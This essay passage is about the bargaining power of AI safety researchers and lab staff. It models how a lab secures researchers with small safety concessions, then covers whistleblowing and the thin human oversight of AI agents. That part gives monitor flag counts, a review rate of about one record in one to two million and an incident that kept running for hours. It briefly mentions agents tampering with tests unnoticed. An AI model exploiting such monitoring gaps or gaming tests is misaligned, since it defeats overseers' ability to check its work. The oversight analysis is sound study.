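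Suppose the reputation a lab gets from employing 50 respected safety researchers is worth $100 million to it, and that a fair exchange would be $1 million of extra safety spending for each researcher. The lab could spend that $50 million and still be $50 million ahead. Instead, it offers each researcher $1,000 of extra safety spending. Each accepts, because turning the job down would lead to no extra safety spending, and the lab spends only $50,000 in total.

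Each researcher is right that $1,000 is better than nothing, but together they have given up almost everything they could have asked for. Each treats everyone else's choice as fixed, as people do when they believe someone else will do the job anyway. The post's title alludes to a similar puzzle about cryptocurrency. If a buyer credibly promises to acquire enough coins to make the currency worthless, every owner should sell at any price above zero.

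The trick works only if researchers are easy to find. If exactly 50 qualified people exist and the lab needs all of them, any one could block the whole benefit by refusing, and so could demand far more than $1,000. With 200 candidates, the lab can ignore anyone who bargains. Programmes that train more safety researchers may therefore weaken researchers' bargaining position while helping safety research.

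A commenter objected that several labs must bid against one another for safety researchers. This is a serious weakness in the model. In the example, each researcher is worth $2 million to a lab, so a rival that wanted the same reputation would offer more than $1,000 to hire one. Competition helps most when candidates compare labs by what the labs do for safety. If candidates mainly compare salaries, labs will raise salaries and the safety premium could stay low.

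Utilitarians also do not have to reason as the model describes. Someone who cares only about results can join a union because 50 people refusing together would achieve more than 50 accepting separately. The post itself suggests that when a community criticises members for joining a reckless company, it can work like collective bargaining by making a weak offer harder to accept.

The evidence for the argument is thin. The author has seen "many people completely sell-out", but doesn't say how many or compare them with people who negotiated successfully. The model also leaves out the possibility that a researcher who joins a lab on weak terms may gain influence later. Part of the argument would be fairly easy to test by asking safety researchers what commitments they requested before accepting a job and which ones they got. If most requested none, the model would describe them rather well.

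### What staff will still be able to see

Staff can also influence a company by telling people what it is doing. This depends more on knowledge and a reputation for honesty than on being hard to replace. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months when the announcement reached a huge audience, and Liguori needed only a copy of her contract. Even if a company could have replaced both of them the next day, it would still have had to deal with what they said. Whistleblower law protects some people who speak out, but not someone who merely threatens to leave.

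Automation also threatens this power, because people can report only what they have seen. Piper describes a near future in which AI agents do most of the work of developing better AI, while people read the agents' reports and try to check that the agents are still on task. People would not have enough attention to follow the agents directly, so they would rely on summaries from systems they could not be sure they could trust.

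Human safety reviewers now see very little of what agents do. In August 2026, Anthropic had around 30,000 agents at work at any one time. Its automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week, and people review about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the flagging rate that the monitors process between 50 and 100 million records a week, so people review roughly one record in every one to two million.

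These figures cover dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Engineers also see some of what their own agents produce, so the share of activity that someone sees must be higher. But an engineer checking whether code works may not notice that an agent has tampered with a test. Anthropic has acknowledged that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

Companies can respond too slowly even when their monitors work. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. A larger incident could overwhelm the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 flags, which would take almost two years to clear at 50 a week, although a company would presumably bring in more people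 during an emergency.

A walkout could make AI development less safe if the people who supervise agents left while the agents kept running, because the company would lose some of its human oversight but not much of its research. Staff who strike over safety would need to demand that the company pause the agents, or make sure that enough reviewers kept working. Few strikers have faced this problem before, although hospital workers often keep emergency care running during a strike for a similar reason.

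Automation could also help staff find out what their employer is doing. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave detailed logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that automating routine tasks could free researchers to spend more time on oversight. An engineer investigating a skipped safety test might find a complete record of who or what decided to skip it. Whether this helps staff depends on which of them are allowed to read the logs and whether their managers give them time to.
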